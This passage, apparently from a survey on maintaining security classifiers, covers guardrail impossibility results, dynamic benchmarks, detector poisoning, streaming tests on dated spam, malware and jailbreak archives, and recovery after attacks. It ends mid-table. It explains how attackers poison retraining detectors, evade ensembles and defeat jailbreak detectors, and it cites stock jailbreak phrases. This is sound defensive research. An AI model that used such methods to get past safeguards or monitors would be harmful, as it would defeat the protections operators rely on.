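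Real chatbots limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this case, but one branch of the proof covers a situation in which the statement about program length is false, so a checker's failure to confirm it there is not a weakness. In practice, nobody has the resources to test every prompt within the length limit.

A related theorem does take usefulness into account. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The paper proves that no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can admit every safe program and no unsafe one. For example, if programs must never perform some forbidden action, a program could search for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture and perform the action only if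 it finds one. That program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so certifying it means proving the conjecture.

The gatekeeper can still block every unsafe program by refusing any program that lacks a certificate, but it will also refuse some safe ones. Longer rulebooks certify more safe programs but never all of them, since any sound rulebook of n bits fails to certify some safe program of roughly n bits. Pérez-Acle doesn't estimate how likely harm is. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty was not typical and came from programs built to cause it.

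Even if every useful set of guardrails has a break, a defender still doesn't know how hard it is to find or how soon somebody will find it. The impossibility result would apply equally to a filter that someone breaks in ten minutes and one that takes a government agency ten years to break. It would also apply to every updated version, since each is still a finite set of guardrails, so by itself it gives no reason to prefer updating the guardrails to leaving them fixed.

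The case for updating defences is economic. Vassilev points out that the proof contains no method for constructing attacks, and that prompts which worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones. In NIST's announcement, he recommends constantly searching for new attacks, continuously updating defences, and preparing to recover quickly. The aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can spend. This aim is sensible, but no theorem in the paper shows that updating achieves it.

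### Why collecting errors can stall

Operators can repeatedly retrain a spam filter on the messages it gets wrong. Researchers who build tests for language models use a similar procedure, called dynamic benchmarking. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt asked in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) whether dynamic benchmarking keeps producing better models.

The assumptions are generous. The first is that a perfect classifier exists, although nobody has found it. Training is also assumed to always produce a classifier whose error rate on the current training mix is at most ε. Human testers then find the full range of that classifier's errors on real data, in their natural proportions, and add them to the mix. The final decision is a majority vote of all the classifiers so far.

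Suppose ε is 1 per cent. The first filter misclassifies at most 1 per cent of mail. The second is trained on equal parts original mail and the first filter's errors. Because it misclassifies at most 1 per cent of this mix, it misclassifies at most 2 per cent of the first filter's errors, so both filters fail together on at most 0.02 per cent of mail. By the same reasoning, the third filter fails together with the first on at most 0.03 per cent and with the second on at most 0.06 per cent. The vote is wrong only when at least two filters are wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of these three bounds, 0.11 per cent. In general the bound is 11ε<sup>2</sup>, plus a term that grows if the original training data differ from real mail.

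After three rounds the guarantee stops improving. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the data and the votes, there are cases in which the error rate never falls below ε<sup>2</sup>/8. For ε = 1 per cent, their construction uses 80,000 equally common messages. Each filter gets 200 of them wrong, including one that every filter misses and 199 that differ from round to round. The testers report all 200 errors each time, but the shared message makes up only 0.5 per cent of each report, so the next filter can miss it again and still be within its allowed 1 per cent error on the training mix. Voting doesn't help, because every filter gets the shared message wrong.

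This is a worst case, and real training could avoid it. Shirali and colleagues therefore simulated the procedure with small classifiers, one for images and one for pairs of sentences. In both simulations the average error stayed above zero, although zero was possible. The error rate early in a run barely predicted the final error. A better predictor was the extent to which the classifiers' shared errors were also errors of the majority vote, which had a correlation of 0.46 with the final error in one simulation and 0.68 in the other.

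Wrong or arbitrary labels make things worse. Some messages are spam to one person and welcome to another, so their labels are close to random and every filter gets many of them wrong. The testers keep reporting these messages as errors, so they displace other messages in the training mix. If 5 per cent of mail has random labels and ε is 1 per cent, the proof implies that such messages make up at least 38 per cent of the training mix after one round.

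A hierarchical design overcomes the ε<sup>2</sup> barrier. The organisers run three rounds and combine the three classifiers by vote. They add the combined classifier's errors to the original data and run three more rounds. They then repeat this process once. If the original data match real data, a final vote among the three combined classifiers has an error rate of at most 543ε<sup>3</sup>. Each later group trains on mistakes that an earlier vote failed to correct, so an error shared by a whole group gets much more weight in the next group's training.

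The large constant offsets part of the improvement from the exponent. At ε = 1 per cent, the hierarchical guarantee is 0.05 per cent, about half the 0.11 per cent from three rounds. When ε is above about 2 per cent, the hierarchical guarantee is the weaker of the two. The design also takes nine sequential rounds, and in some cases its error rate stays at ε<sup>3</sup>/2 or more.

For security, the model is optimistic. An attacker who discovered the one message in 80,000 that every filter misses would not report it along with 199 others. Like the attacker in Goodfellow's calculation, they would send it again and again. The model also holds the real mail fixed, so it leaves out adversarial drift. (Experiments with human adversaries test whether the gains survive in practice.)

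### Poisoning a detector that keeps retraining

The testers in a dynamic benchmark are honest, but Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied what happens when an attacker supplies some of the new training data. Their detector averages past examples of normal traffic to get a centre, then flags anything farther from the centre than a fixed radius. It updates the centre with each new example it accepts.

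The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious input that lies outside the radius. They know everything about the detector and can add data but can't alter existing data. Their best method is to send inputs just inside the boundary, in the direction of the malicious one. Each accepted input moves the centre slightly in that direction, so the next can be a little farther out. Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress as the distance the centre has moved, in radii.

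If the detector starts with n examples and never discards any, then i poisoned inputs move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Each new input moves the centre less as the data set grows, so the number of poisoned inputs needed grows exponentially with distance. With n = 1,000, it takes about 1,700 inputs to move the centre by one radius and about 147,000 to move it by five.

A detector that never discards old data adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes. The usual remedy is to keep only a fixed number of examples, n, but this makes poisoning easier. The attacker can then move the centre by i/n radii with i inputs, so when n is 1,000, moving it five radii takes only 5,000 inputs. Kloft and Laskov prove this for two ways of discarding old data. Their simulations show that a third way, discarding the example most similar to the new one, doesn't prevent steady progress either.

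The defender is in a much better position if the attacker supplies only a share ν of the training data. Legitimate inputs then pull the centre back towards its starting point, and the pull gets stronger as the centre moves away. At a distance of D radii, the attacker's average push per input is proportional to ν and the pull back is proportional to (1 − ν)D. The two balance at

D = ν/(1 − ν),

and the centre's expected displacement never exceeds that, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5 per cent of the data can move it by about 0.05 radii, one with 20 per cent by 0.25 radii, and one with half the data by a full radius.

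This bound assumes that the detector accepts every legitimate input, even after the centre has moved. In practice it would start rejecting some of them, which weakens the pull back and helps the attacker. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the false positive rate rises above a limit α, the operator stops the updates and restores a safe version. The bound becomes (ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)). With ν at 5 per cent and α at 0.5 per cent, it rises from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. In tests with recorded web traffic and 20 kinds of attack, they calculated that an attacker would need between about 5.5 and 15 per cent of the training data, depending on the attack.

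A bound that holds forever is rare in this field, but this one applies to only one simple detector and assumes that legitimate traffic keeps the same average. Change in that traffic is the main reason to keep retraining, and if the traffic drifts towards the malicious input by itself, the attacker needs a smaller push. An attacker may be unable to supply 15 per cent of the traffic on a busy website but may easily do so on a quiet one, where a few hundred requests could be most of the day's traffic.

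### What to measure, and what averages hide

To estimate regret, an operator needs a record of the resources each attack took, and an estimate of what the same attacks would have taken against fixed alternatives. Few operators know what resources their attackers use. A tester who runs the attacks can measure this, including the resources needed for a break, which the impossibility theorems do not specify. The tester has to repeat the measurement for each version, with an attacker who has seen the update.

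To measure progress per round, a tester could check each new version on fresh data and count the errors it shares with earlier versions. A stable error rate could mean that each version makes new mistakes or that the same weakness has survived every round of retraining. A surviving weakness is much more useful to an attacker. If the system learns from incoming data, the operator should estimate what share of that data an attacker supplies. Poisoned inputs are hard to count because they are designed to look normal, but the share of traffic from unverified sources gives a cautious upper limit.

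Regret is an average, so it is a poor guide when one attack can do permanent damage. If an attacker succeeds only in the first of 1,000 rounds, the attack success rate is 0.1 per cent. That is excellent if the attacker got one spam message into an inbox, but not if they copied a hospital's patient records, because the 999 later failures don't undo the breach.

The reactive defender is especially exposed to this kind of harm. In the version of the method for unknown links, the defender spends nothing on a link until somebody has attacked it, so an attack that uses only new links costs the attacker nothing. The regret bound allows for this because each link can be new only once, so over enough rounds the free attacks hardly affect the average. Barth and colleagues accept that reacting is unsuitable against catastrophic attacks, since the defender may have no next round in which to apply what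 it learned. For such attacks, the cost and hold time of the first break matter more than any average over later rounds. Restoring a safe version, as Kloft and Laskov propose, repairs the detector but can't recover what an intruder has already taken.

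## Streaming tests on dated attacks

Theorems about retraining have to assume something about how attacks change. Archives of old spam, malware and jailbreaks record how attacks actually changed. Researchers replay these archives in streaming tests to measure how quickly a detector goes out of date and how much retraining helps.

### Test, then train

A tester with two years of labelled email would proceed as follows:

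1. Sort the messages by date.
2. Train the filter on the first few months.
3. Have the filter classify the next month's messages without their labels.
4. Score the results for that month.
5. Reveal the labels to the filter, after as long a delay as its operator would face in practice.
6. Retrain the filter, move on a month, and repeat from step 3.

Researchers call this test-then-train evaluation, or prequential evaluation, from "predictive" and "sequential". The filter classifies each message before training on it. The period can be as short as one message. To find out how a detector performs over time without maintenance, the tester skips steps 5 and 6.

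Label delay, the wait in step 5, is easy to forget. Suppose every label arrives 30 days after its message, and the operator retrains every 30 days. A new kind of spam that first appears on day 1 gets its first label on day 31, one day after the first retraining, so the filter learns nothing about it until day 60. A better learning algorithm won't shorten the repair time unless it can learn without labels.

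### Three years of spam trials

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test their programs on shared data, ran a spam track that worked this way from 2005 to 2007. Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* describes the first year, in which the organisers tested 53 filters. Their software gave each filter one message at a time, recorded its classification, and immediately supplied the correct label.

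Immediate correction assumes a user who reads each message on arrival and never makes a mistake. Real users do make mistakes. One of the private collections held about 49,000 messages sent to one person, who had been reporting the errors of an ordinary spam filter. When Cormack and Lynam rechecked the labels, they found 421 spam messages marked as legitimate. A good filter would have flagged these messages, and they would have been counted as false positives. Uncorrected, the labels would have made the best filters' false positive rates look more than ten times too high.

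The following year, the organisers delayed giving filters the correct labels. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes random delays averaging 500 to 1,000 messages, or several days' mail. The organisers scored filters by the chance that a random spam message gets a lower spam score than a random legitimate one. For the filter that did best with immediate labels, the delay raised this chance from 0.03 to 0.19 per cent. For another filter, it rose only from 0.04 to 0.11 per cent, the best result with delayed labels. A tester who ignores label delay may therefore overrate a filter and pick the wrong one.

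In its last year, the TREC Spam Track also allowed for users who never report errors, and let filters request a limited number of labels (Cormack, *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview*, 2007). One version of the test gave filters the correct labels for the first 10,000 of 75,419 messages and none after that, according to Cormack and Lynam's notes on the *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*.

### What mixed dates do to a score

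Many malware researchers ignored dates. They used cross-validation, in which the tester splits the data at random into, say, ten parts, and the detector classifies each part after training on the other nine. The detector may then classify apps from 2014 after training on apps from 2016. Malware also comes in families of close variants, and training on one variant is often enough for the detector to recognize the rest. When a new family appears in real life, the training data contain no variant of it.

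Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much malware detectors' scores change when they are tested only on apps newer than their training data. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malicious, and re-tested published detectors using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1. When the training and test sets both mixed apps from different dates, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid scored 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

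Pendlebury and colleagues set three constraints for a realistic test. The first is that every training app must be older than every test app.

The second rule is that the malicious and legitimate apps in each test period must come from that same period. If the malware is older than the legitimate apps, a detector can tell them apart by recognising newer Android functions, without learning anything about malware. TREC's first public email collection breaks this rule. Cormack and Lynam combined emails from the energy company Enron, mostly from 2001 and 2002, with spam from 2005, and rewrote the spam's headers to match. They searched for details that still gave the spam away and removed a few, such as wrong daylight saving times, but they may have missed others. The 2007 collection avoids the problem because it consists of all the mail that one server received in three months.

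The third constraint is that the test data must contain a realistic share of malware, which Pendlebury and colleagues put at about 10 per cent for Android. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of malware and wrongly flags 5 per cent of legitimate apps. Among 100 malicious and 900 legitimate apps, it makes 80 correct detections and 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.71. Among 900 malicious and 100 legitimate apps, it makes 720 correct detections and 5 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.89. The score rises, although the detector is no better, because the second set has more malware and fewer legitimate apps to flag wrongly.

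An unrealistic proportion of malicious apps can also hide the effect of time. When 90 per cent of both the training and the test apps were malicious, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 with mixed dates and 0.96 with correct ones, so the fall from 0.83 to 0.32 practically disappeared.

The labels are still a weakness. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as legitimate if none did, and they left out the rest as doubtful. They used no apps from after 2016, because earlier research had found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. Settled labels are right for scoring, but they are more reliable than the labels an operator would have for monthly retraining, who must use the verdicts available at the time.

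### One number for a long test

To compare detectors over a whole test, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time, or AUT:

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × the sum, for k = 1 to N − 1, of (f(k) + f(k + 1))/2.

Here f(k) is the score in period k, usually F1, and N is the number of periods. AUT is the average height of the line that joins the scores, and a perfect detector has an AUT of 1.

Over 24 months, a neural network that used DREBIN's features had an AUT of 0.64, DREBIN had 0.58 and MaMaDroid had 0.32. The best figures in the original papers would have put MaMaDroid first. DREBIN beat the neural network in the first few months, so which of those two is better depends on how long the operator plans to run the detector without retraining it.

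AUT doesn't show how a detector's performance changes from month to month. Suppose a detector's monthly scores are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and the AUT is the mean of these averages, 0.75. A second detector that scores 0.75 every month has the same AUT. By the fifth month the first detector is much worse and still declining, but an operator who saw only the AUT would have no reason to prefer the second. The monthly scores should always be reported with the AUT.

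AUT is more useful for judging how much maintenance helps. Pendlebury and colleagues updated DREBIN every month with labels for the share of new apps on which its predictions were least certain.

| Apps labelled over two years | DREBIN's AUT |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 |
| 709 | 0.71 |
| 3,589 | 0.78 |
| 7,189 | 0.80 |
| 71,988 (all of them) | 0.82 |

The first 709 labels bring more than half of the possible improvement. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, 709 labels take nine days and the full set takes 900 days. They warn that performance may vary over time even with retraining, and the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), repeats this warning.

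### When confidence scores go stale

Choosing the apps a detector is least certain about works only if the detector tends to be uncertain where it is wrong. Operators depend on this even more after release, because they have no labels for most of the apps that arrive and use the detector's confidence to decide which ones an analyst should check. If the detector wrongly accepts an app with high confidence, nobody checks it.

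Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, propose a set of metrics called AURORA to test a malware detector's reliability and stability. They call a detector reliable if its wrong predictions have lower confidence than its correct ones, and stable if this ranking, its F1 and the analysts' workload stay steady over time.

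Their main reliability metric, E-AURC, ranks predictions from most to least confident and averages the error rates among the top one, the top two and so on. It then subtracts the average for a perfect ranking, which puts every error last. Suppose one of four predictions is wrong. If the wrong one is ranked last, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 25 per cent, which average about 6 per cent. If it is ranked first, they are 100, 50, 33 and 25 per cent, which average about 52 per cent. E-AURC is therefore zero for the first ranking and about 46 percentage points for the second. Errors near the top of the ranking raise E-AURC most, and analysts are least likely to see them.

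Two simpler metrics apply at a fixed workload. One is the share of a month's errors that fall among the 400 apps the detector is least certain about. The other is the change in F1 when the detector abstains on uncertain cases.

Herzog and colleagues measure stability with the Theil–Sen slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of months. It would be −10 points a month for the declining detector in the AUT example and zero for the steady one. They calculate it for F1, the quality of the confidence ranking, and the gap between the number of apps a detector refers to analysts and the number it was supposed to refer.

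They tested 16 combinations of detector and confidence score on Android apps from 2021 to 2024, and updated each detector every month with 400 new labels. The F1 of all 16 fell over the 30 scored months by 0.8 to 1.6 points a month, so even the slowest decline adds up to about 24 points. The highest average F1 was only 0.435.

The detector with the highest F1 did not have the best confidence ranking. No combination placed more than 31 per cent of its errors among the 400 least certain apps, compared with about 12 per cent expected from picking 400 apps at random. CADE, one of the detectors, assigns lower confidence to apps that are further from its training examples. Its error rate among the 1 per cent of apps with the highest confidence was 16.8 per cent, about twice the average, because many of the apps it misclassified were close to those examples.

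Withholding judgement on uncertain cases worsened results for nine of the 16 combinations. These detectors often assigned low confidence to malware they had correctly identified, so withholding judgement removed correct detections faster than errors. The choice of confidence score could determine whether it helped or hurt. For one detector, using the same predictions, one score lowered F1 by 13 points and another raised it by 4.

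How fast detectors decline also depends on the data. Herzog and colleagues ran five of the methods on three older collections of apps. F1 fell slightly on one, stayed level on another and mostly rose on the third, so "a point a month" is not a general rate at which malware detectors age. On the third collection, one detector's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month when it had 50 new labels a month, but its confidence scores became less reliable, which F1 does not measure. Over the same period, the chance that it was less confident in a wrong prediction than in a right one fell from 76 to 46 per cent, where random confidence scores would give 50.

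AURORA assumes that analysts label apps immediately and correctly, so the real results would probably be worse.

### Jailbreaks from 2023

Jailbreak detectors also become less effective over time. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged, its false negative rate rose from 0.2 per cent to 5.5 per cent in nine months.

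The researchers then retrained the detector every week without any new human labels. Each week they used the current detector to label the new prompts, treated those labels as correct, and trained the next detector on all the data so far. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, this self-labelling cut the average false negative rate from about 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Retraining with the true label of every prompt did no better. If this result held generally, delays in getting true labels would hardly matter.

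Piet and colleagues attribute the success to slow drift. A new jailbreak usually resembled an older one closely enough for the current detector to catch it, and the next detector could then learn whatever was new about it. Self-labelling fails when a new jailbreak differs too much from older ones for the detector to catch it. The missed jailbreak goes into the next training set marked as harmless, and the retrained detector becomes more likely to miss it again.

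A detector can perform adequately even if it starts with one week of human labels instead of a month. The next table gives false negative rates for detectors that started this way, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Retraining | With true labels | With its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Weekly | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Monthly | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| Every two months | 0.3% | 3.7% |

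With so little to start from, self-labelling was worse than no retraining, and longer intervals between retraining made it worse still. Self-labelling did somewhat better at a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent, where weekly retraining cut the false negative rate from 4.5 to 2.7 per cent, but retraining every two months brought no improvement. Piet and colleagues ran each of these comparisons only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

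Training on less data had a similar effect. After a month of human labels, a detector that retrained weekly on its own labels for all the data had a false negative rate of 0.2 per cent. Using only the least certain half of the data raised the rate to 2.2 per cent, slightly above the 2.0 per cent of the detector that never retrained. DREBIN's results suggest the opposite approach. The difference comes from who supplies the labels, since uncertain cases are the most useful ones for a human to label but also the ones a detector is most likely to label wrongly.

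Self-labelling also fails when an attack is entirely new. Piet and colleagues tested the self-labelling detector on jailbreaks from two automated methods, which produce prompts unlike any in their data. Among the prompts that drew a harmful reply, the detector caught 10 per cent of those from one method and 14 per cent of those from the other.

For such cases they built a second system, active monitoring, which examines a prompt's effect instead of its wording. When a chatbot gives a harmful reply, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, it reports a universal jailbreak. It caught 51 per cent of the successful prompts from one of the new methods and 79 per cent from the other. On the main dataset it missed 4.1 per cent of successful jailbreaks at a 1 per cent false positive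 rate, a worse result than the self-labelling detector's. It is better suited to alerting analysts to new attacks than to blocking known ones, since it starts only after the model has produced a harmful reply.

The way the researchers built the dataset probably favours self-labelling. Some 3,000 of the jailbreaks are copies of 76 texts, an average of about 40 copies each, from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. Because nobody had recorded how often people used each text, Piet and colleagues drew ten a day at random, favouring texts that had many votes or were gaining them quickly. They attached a different harmful request to each copy. Much of the drift is therefore a change in which known texts were popular, and a detector that has learned one copy should easily detect the next.

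The false positive rate of 0.1 per cent is also imprecise, because in this dataset it amounts to fewer than 20 harmless prompts.

### Old detectors under fresh attack

In all these tests the attacks came from the archive. A tester can also take a detector that has aged and attack it afresh, to find out whether drift makes it easier to fool. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) reports such an experiment on Android apps from 2008 to 2020, with seven types of classifier and three deployment protocols:

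- **Same-year:** the detector trains and is tested on apps from one year, which gives the baseline.
- **Cross-year:** the detector trains on one year and then faces later years without updates.
- **Expanding-window:** the detector trains on all data up to a given year and then faces later years.

For each protocol, the researchers altered test apps to fool the detector. They measured adversarial accuracy, the share of altered apps that the detector still classified correctly, and attack success rate, the share of its previously correct answers that the alterations reversed. Three more metrics compare a later year with the same-year baseline: the fall in adversarial accuracy (RobustDrop), the difference in attack success rate, and the later attack success rate divided by the baseline rate (the adversarial amplification factor, or AAF).

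If adversarial accuracy falls from 70 to 60 per cent while the attack success rate rises from 10 to 15 per cent, RobustDrop is 10 points, the change in attack success is 5 points, and the AAF is 1.5. The AAF is unreliable when the baseline attack success rate is close to zero. For example, a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent gives an AAF of 3, although the attack still almost always fails.

Without updates, RobustDrop grew with the number of years between training and testing. The rank correlation was 0.56 to 0.76, depending on the features and on whether the apps ran on real phones or on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. The next table gives the average results for the emulator. Static features are what an app declares, such as the permissions it requests. Dynamic features are counts of the system calls it makes while running.

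| Features | Training data | Accuracy without attack | Adversarial accuracy | Attack success rate | RobustDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | One year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% | 10.5 points |
| Static | All years so far | 82.7% | 56.3% | 25.6% | 3.6 points |
| Dynamic | One year | 74.3% | 72.8% | 0.3% | 18.0 points |
| Dynamic | All years so far | 60.5% | 57.2% | 3.1% | 22.7 points |

The paper's main conclusion is that cumulative retraining reduces the loss of robustness but doesn't remove it. The results for static features support this, with RobustDrop falling by about two thirds on the emulator and from 9.6 to 1.4 points on real phones. The improvement came only partly from having more data. A detector trained on a sample from all the years, about the size of a single-year training set, had a RobustDrop of 6.8 points on the emulator. Training on only the latest three years gave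 10.5 points, no better than training on one year.

For dynamic features, cumulative retraining lowered accuracy by about 14 points on the emulator and 9 on real phones, even without an attack. The researchers suggest that old data can dilute what a detector learns about recent apps. Cumulative retraining also raised the attack success rate in all four settings, including those where adversarial accuracy improved. Both can rise together because adversarial accuracy is measured on every altered app, while attack success is measured only on apps that the detector classified correctly before they were altered. It is therefore fair to say that cumulative retraining partly restores robustness, but only as measured by adversarial accuracy and for one kind of feature.

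Another problem is that RobustDrop includes ordinary ageing. If an attack reverses 1 per cent of a detector's correct answers in every year tested, and accuracy without attack falls from 95 to 75 per cent, adversarial accuracy falls from about 94 to 74 per cent. RobustDrop is then about 20 points, even though the attack is no more effective than before. Something similar happened with the dynamic features, where the attack hardly ever worked against detectors trained on a single year. The evidence that drift makes detectors easier to fool comes mainly from the static features.

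The attacks were weak. The researchers designed them against a simple stand-in model and then tried them on the real detectors. They changed only the numbers that describe an app, without building a working app to match. A second attack method had a success rate of zero because rounding its changes to permitted values removed most or all of them. The researchers rightly do not count that result as robustness.

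This is still not a cyclic test, because no attacker responds to the retraining.

### Attackers who had other targets

The main limit of every streaming test is that the recorded attackers were reacting to the systems of their own time. Votes on JailbreakChat reflected what worked on the chatbots of 2023, and Piet and colleagues state that they assume an attacker unaware of their detector. The spammers had never seen most of the filters in the 2006 trials, which limits Cormack's conclusion from those trials that "spammers have not defeated filters".

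Replaying dated attacks usually makes the system under test look more secure than it is. When Piet and colleagues searched for jailbreaks to include in their test, they found that many popular ones contained stock phrases such as "if you have understood". A detector that relied on those phrases could do well on months of replayed prompts, but if a company released it, attackers could simply delete the phrases.

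Past defences also influence what gets into the archive. One of the private collections in the 2005 spam trials left out the spam that Gmail had caught at one of the owner's addresses, so the only spam left from that address had got past Gmail's filter. A new filter that worked like Gmail's would look poor on that spam, while one that worked differently would look good, partly because spammers had not yet had a reason to evade it.

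Replay is least informative about the effect of an update, because a successful update gives real attackers a reason to change method. The benefit of retraining may therefore not last as long as the replay suggests, and measuring how long it lasts requires a cyclic test.

A bad result in a streaming test is still strong evidence, because a detector that misses more and more attacks by people who weren't trying to evade it is unlikely to do better against people who are. The false positive rate should also be close to the rate in real use, because legitimate users seldom change their behaviour to suit a detector. Testing a filter on a year of ordinary email or harmless prompts includes the seasonal changes that a one-shot test leaves out.

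Replay is also the easiest way to test a maintenance routine. A tester can run several years of data in days and give every system the same stream, then vary the label delay, the number of labels or the retraining interval one at a time.

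## Experiments on recovery after a successful attack

Retraining can repair a classifier only if the attacks it missed differ from legitimate inputs in some feature the classifier can use. Archives of old attacks are a poor guide to whether new attacks will differ in this way, because attackers choose what to imitate according to the classifier they are trying to evade. Some researchers have therefore attacked their own classifiers in the laboratory and examined what the defender could do afterwards. Others have tested how well a repair works when the defender has seen only a few attacks, and whether attackers can exploit the retraining.

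### Attacks that retraining can't undo

Sethi and colleagues begin with a classifier with two yes-or-no features. Its training data consist of one legitimate example, which has both features, and one malicious example, which has neither. The classifier accepts any input with at least one of the features, so an attacker can evade it with (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), where 1 means the feature is present.

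If the attacker uses (1, 0), the defender can retrain the classifier to require the second feature, which blocks the attack and still admits the legitimate example. Requiring the first feature blocks (0, 1) in the same way. The defender cannot block (1, 1) without also blocking the legitimate example, because the two are identical. If the attacker picks among the three at random, the defender can recover two times in three.

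Sethi and colleagues call an attack like (1, 1) data nullification, a term from earlier work. To recover, the defender has to find new features and collect new training data, as engineers did when spammers put their messages inside pictures. The attack is also hard to notice because it causes no unusual change in the incoming data. It can still do harm because features describe only part of an input. For example, a filter that counts suspicious words can't distinguish a fraudulent invoice from a real one.

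The example extends to N yes-or-no features, with a legitimate example that has all of them and a malicious one that has none. The strictest rule accepts only inputs with all N features. A random probe gets past it once in 2<sup>N</sup> tries, but any probe that does is an exact copy of the legitimate example. A rule that checks a single feature lets through half of all random probes, and only one in 2<sup>N−1</sup> of those is an exact copy. With ten features there are 1,024 possible inputs:

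| To be accepted, an input must have | Inputs accepted | Chance that an accepted input copies the legitimate example |
|---|---|---|
| One particular feature | 512 | 1 in 512 |
| More than half of the features | 386 | 1 in 386 |
| All of five features, chosen at random each time | 32 | 1 in 32 |
| All ten features | 1 | Certain |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that a very strict classifier may be a bad choice for a defender who expects repeated attacks. The table supports this only for some attackers. Under every rule, a random probe has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being both accepted and an exact copy, so the strict rule removes the repairable attacks without making the irreparable one any more likely on a given try.

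The outcome depends on when the attacker stops. An attacker who stops at the first success needs about two tries against the single-feature rule, and the defender can nearly always repair the damage. Against the strict rule, the same attacker needs 1,024 tries on average, and the damage is always irreparable. But an attacker who gives up after 100 tries has only about a 9 per cent chance of getting past the strict rule.

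### Attack success and disagreement

Sethi and colleagues then attacked trained classifiers, using five small datasets with 500 to 11,055 examples and 10 to 46 features. One was synthetic, one recorded the mouse movements of people and bots, and one described phishing and legitimate web pages. The other two were pairs of handwritten digits, with one digit of each pair treated as the malicious class. The simulated attacker submitted inputs, learned only whether the classifier accepted them, and then generated more inputs like the accepted ones.

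The effective attack rate is an attack success rate, the share of these attack inputs that the defender's classifier accepts. The new metric, adversarial margin density (AMD), estimates how many of the successful attacks would look odd to a defender who checked them against all the features.

To calculate AMD, the researchers train an ensemble of 50 simple classifiers on the original training data, each using a random half of the features. The classifiers then vote on every attack that got past the defender. AMD is the share of those attacks on which the vote shares for "legitimate" and "malicious" differ by no more than 0.5, which means that 13 to 37 of the 50 votes are for "legitimate". If 80 of 100 attacks succeed and the vote is this close on 20 of them, the effective attack rate is 0.80 and the AMD is 20/80, or 0.25. A high AMD suggests that the attacker has imitated some features of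 legitimate data but not others, which gives the defender something to detect and retrain on.

The experiments mainly compared one-class and two-class classifiers. A one-class classifier learns only what legitimate inputs look like and rejects everything else. A two-class classifier learns a boundary between legitimate and malicious examples and accepts anything on the legitimate side, however unusual.

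| Data | Classifier | Effective attack rate | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 features | One-class | 0.56 | 0 |
| Synthetic, 2 features | Two-class | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Synthetic, 10 features | One-class | 0.04 | 0 |
| Synthetic, 10 features | Two-class | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Mouse movements | One-class | 0.88 | 0 |
| Mouse movements | Two-class | 0.99 | 0.14 |

On the ten-feature data, the one-class classifier would look far more secure in a one-shot test, with 4 per cent of attacks succeeding compared with 99 per cent for the other classifier. The ranking is reversed when the two are compared by AMD.

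It is less clear that the defender should reverse it too. Out of 100 attacks, the one-class classifier lets in 4, none of which divides the ensemble. The two-class classifier lets in 99, of which about 28 divide the ensemble and 71 don't. A defender who wants to minimise unnoticed attacks would still choose the one-class classifier. The two-class classifier is better only if the 28 lead the defender to discover the attack and retraining then stops the other 71. The mouse-movement data support the argument better, because the strict classifier stopped only 12 per cent of those attacks and the rest left no sign of disagreement.

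AMD also has a flaw as a measure of detectability, because it counts only close votes. If the ensemble votes 45 to 5 that a successful attack is malicious, the attack lowers the AMD, although it should be the easiest kind to spot. An AMD of zero could therefore mean that the attacks are perfect copies of legitimate inputs or that they are obvious fakes. Sethi and colleagues also used a cruder measure, the share of attack inputs that fell within the region occupied by legitimate training data. For mouse movements, it was 23 per cent with the one-class classifier and 1 per cent with the two-class one, which supports the first explanation for one-class classifiers. They call this measure ad hoc, and didn't use it on the phishing pages or the digits because they couldn't train an accurate one-class classifier on them.

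Two common ways of strengthening a classifier did little against a more careful attacker. When the defender classified inputs by a vote among classifiers that used different features, AMD averaged 0.50 over the five datasets. It fell to 0.12 when the attacker trained a similar ensemble on the replies to its probes and discarded any input on which the ensemble's members disagreed. Adding randomness to the defender's replies cut the effective attack rate by an average of 22.9 per cent, but an attacker who submitted each probe five times reversed most of that reduction.

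### Hiding half of the features

As a remedy, Sethi and colleagues propose leaving some informative features out of the released classifier. Attackers know that the features exist, but they cannot learn by probing which of the unused ones are informative. In the experiment, the defender held back a random half.

| Data | AMD, all features in use | AMD, half held back | Attacks accepted by a classifier trained on the held-back half |
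|---|---|---|---|
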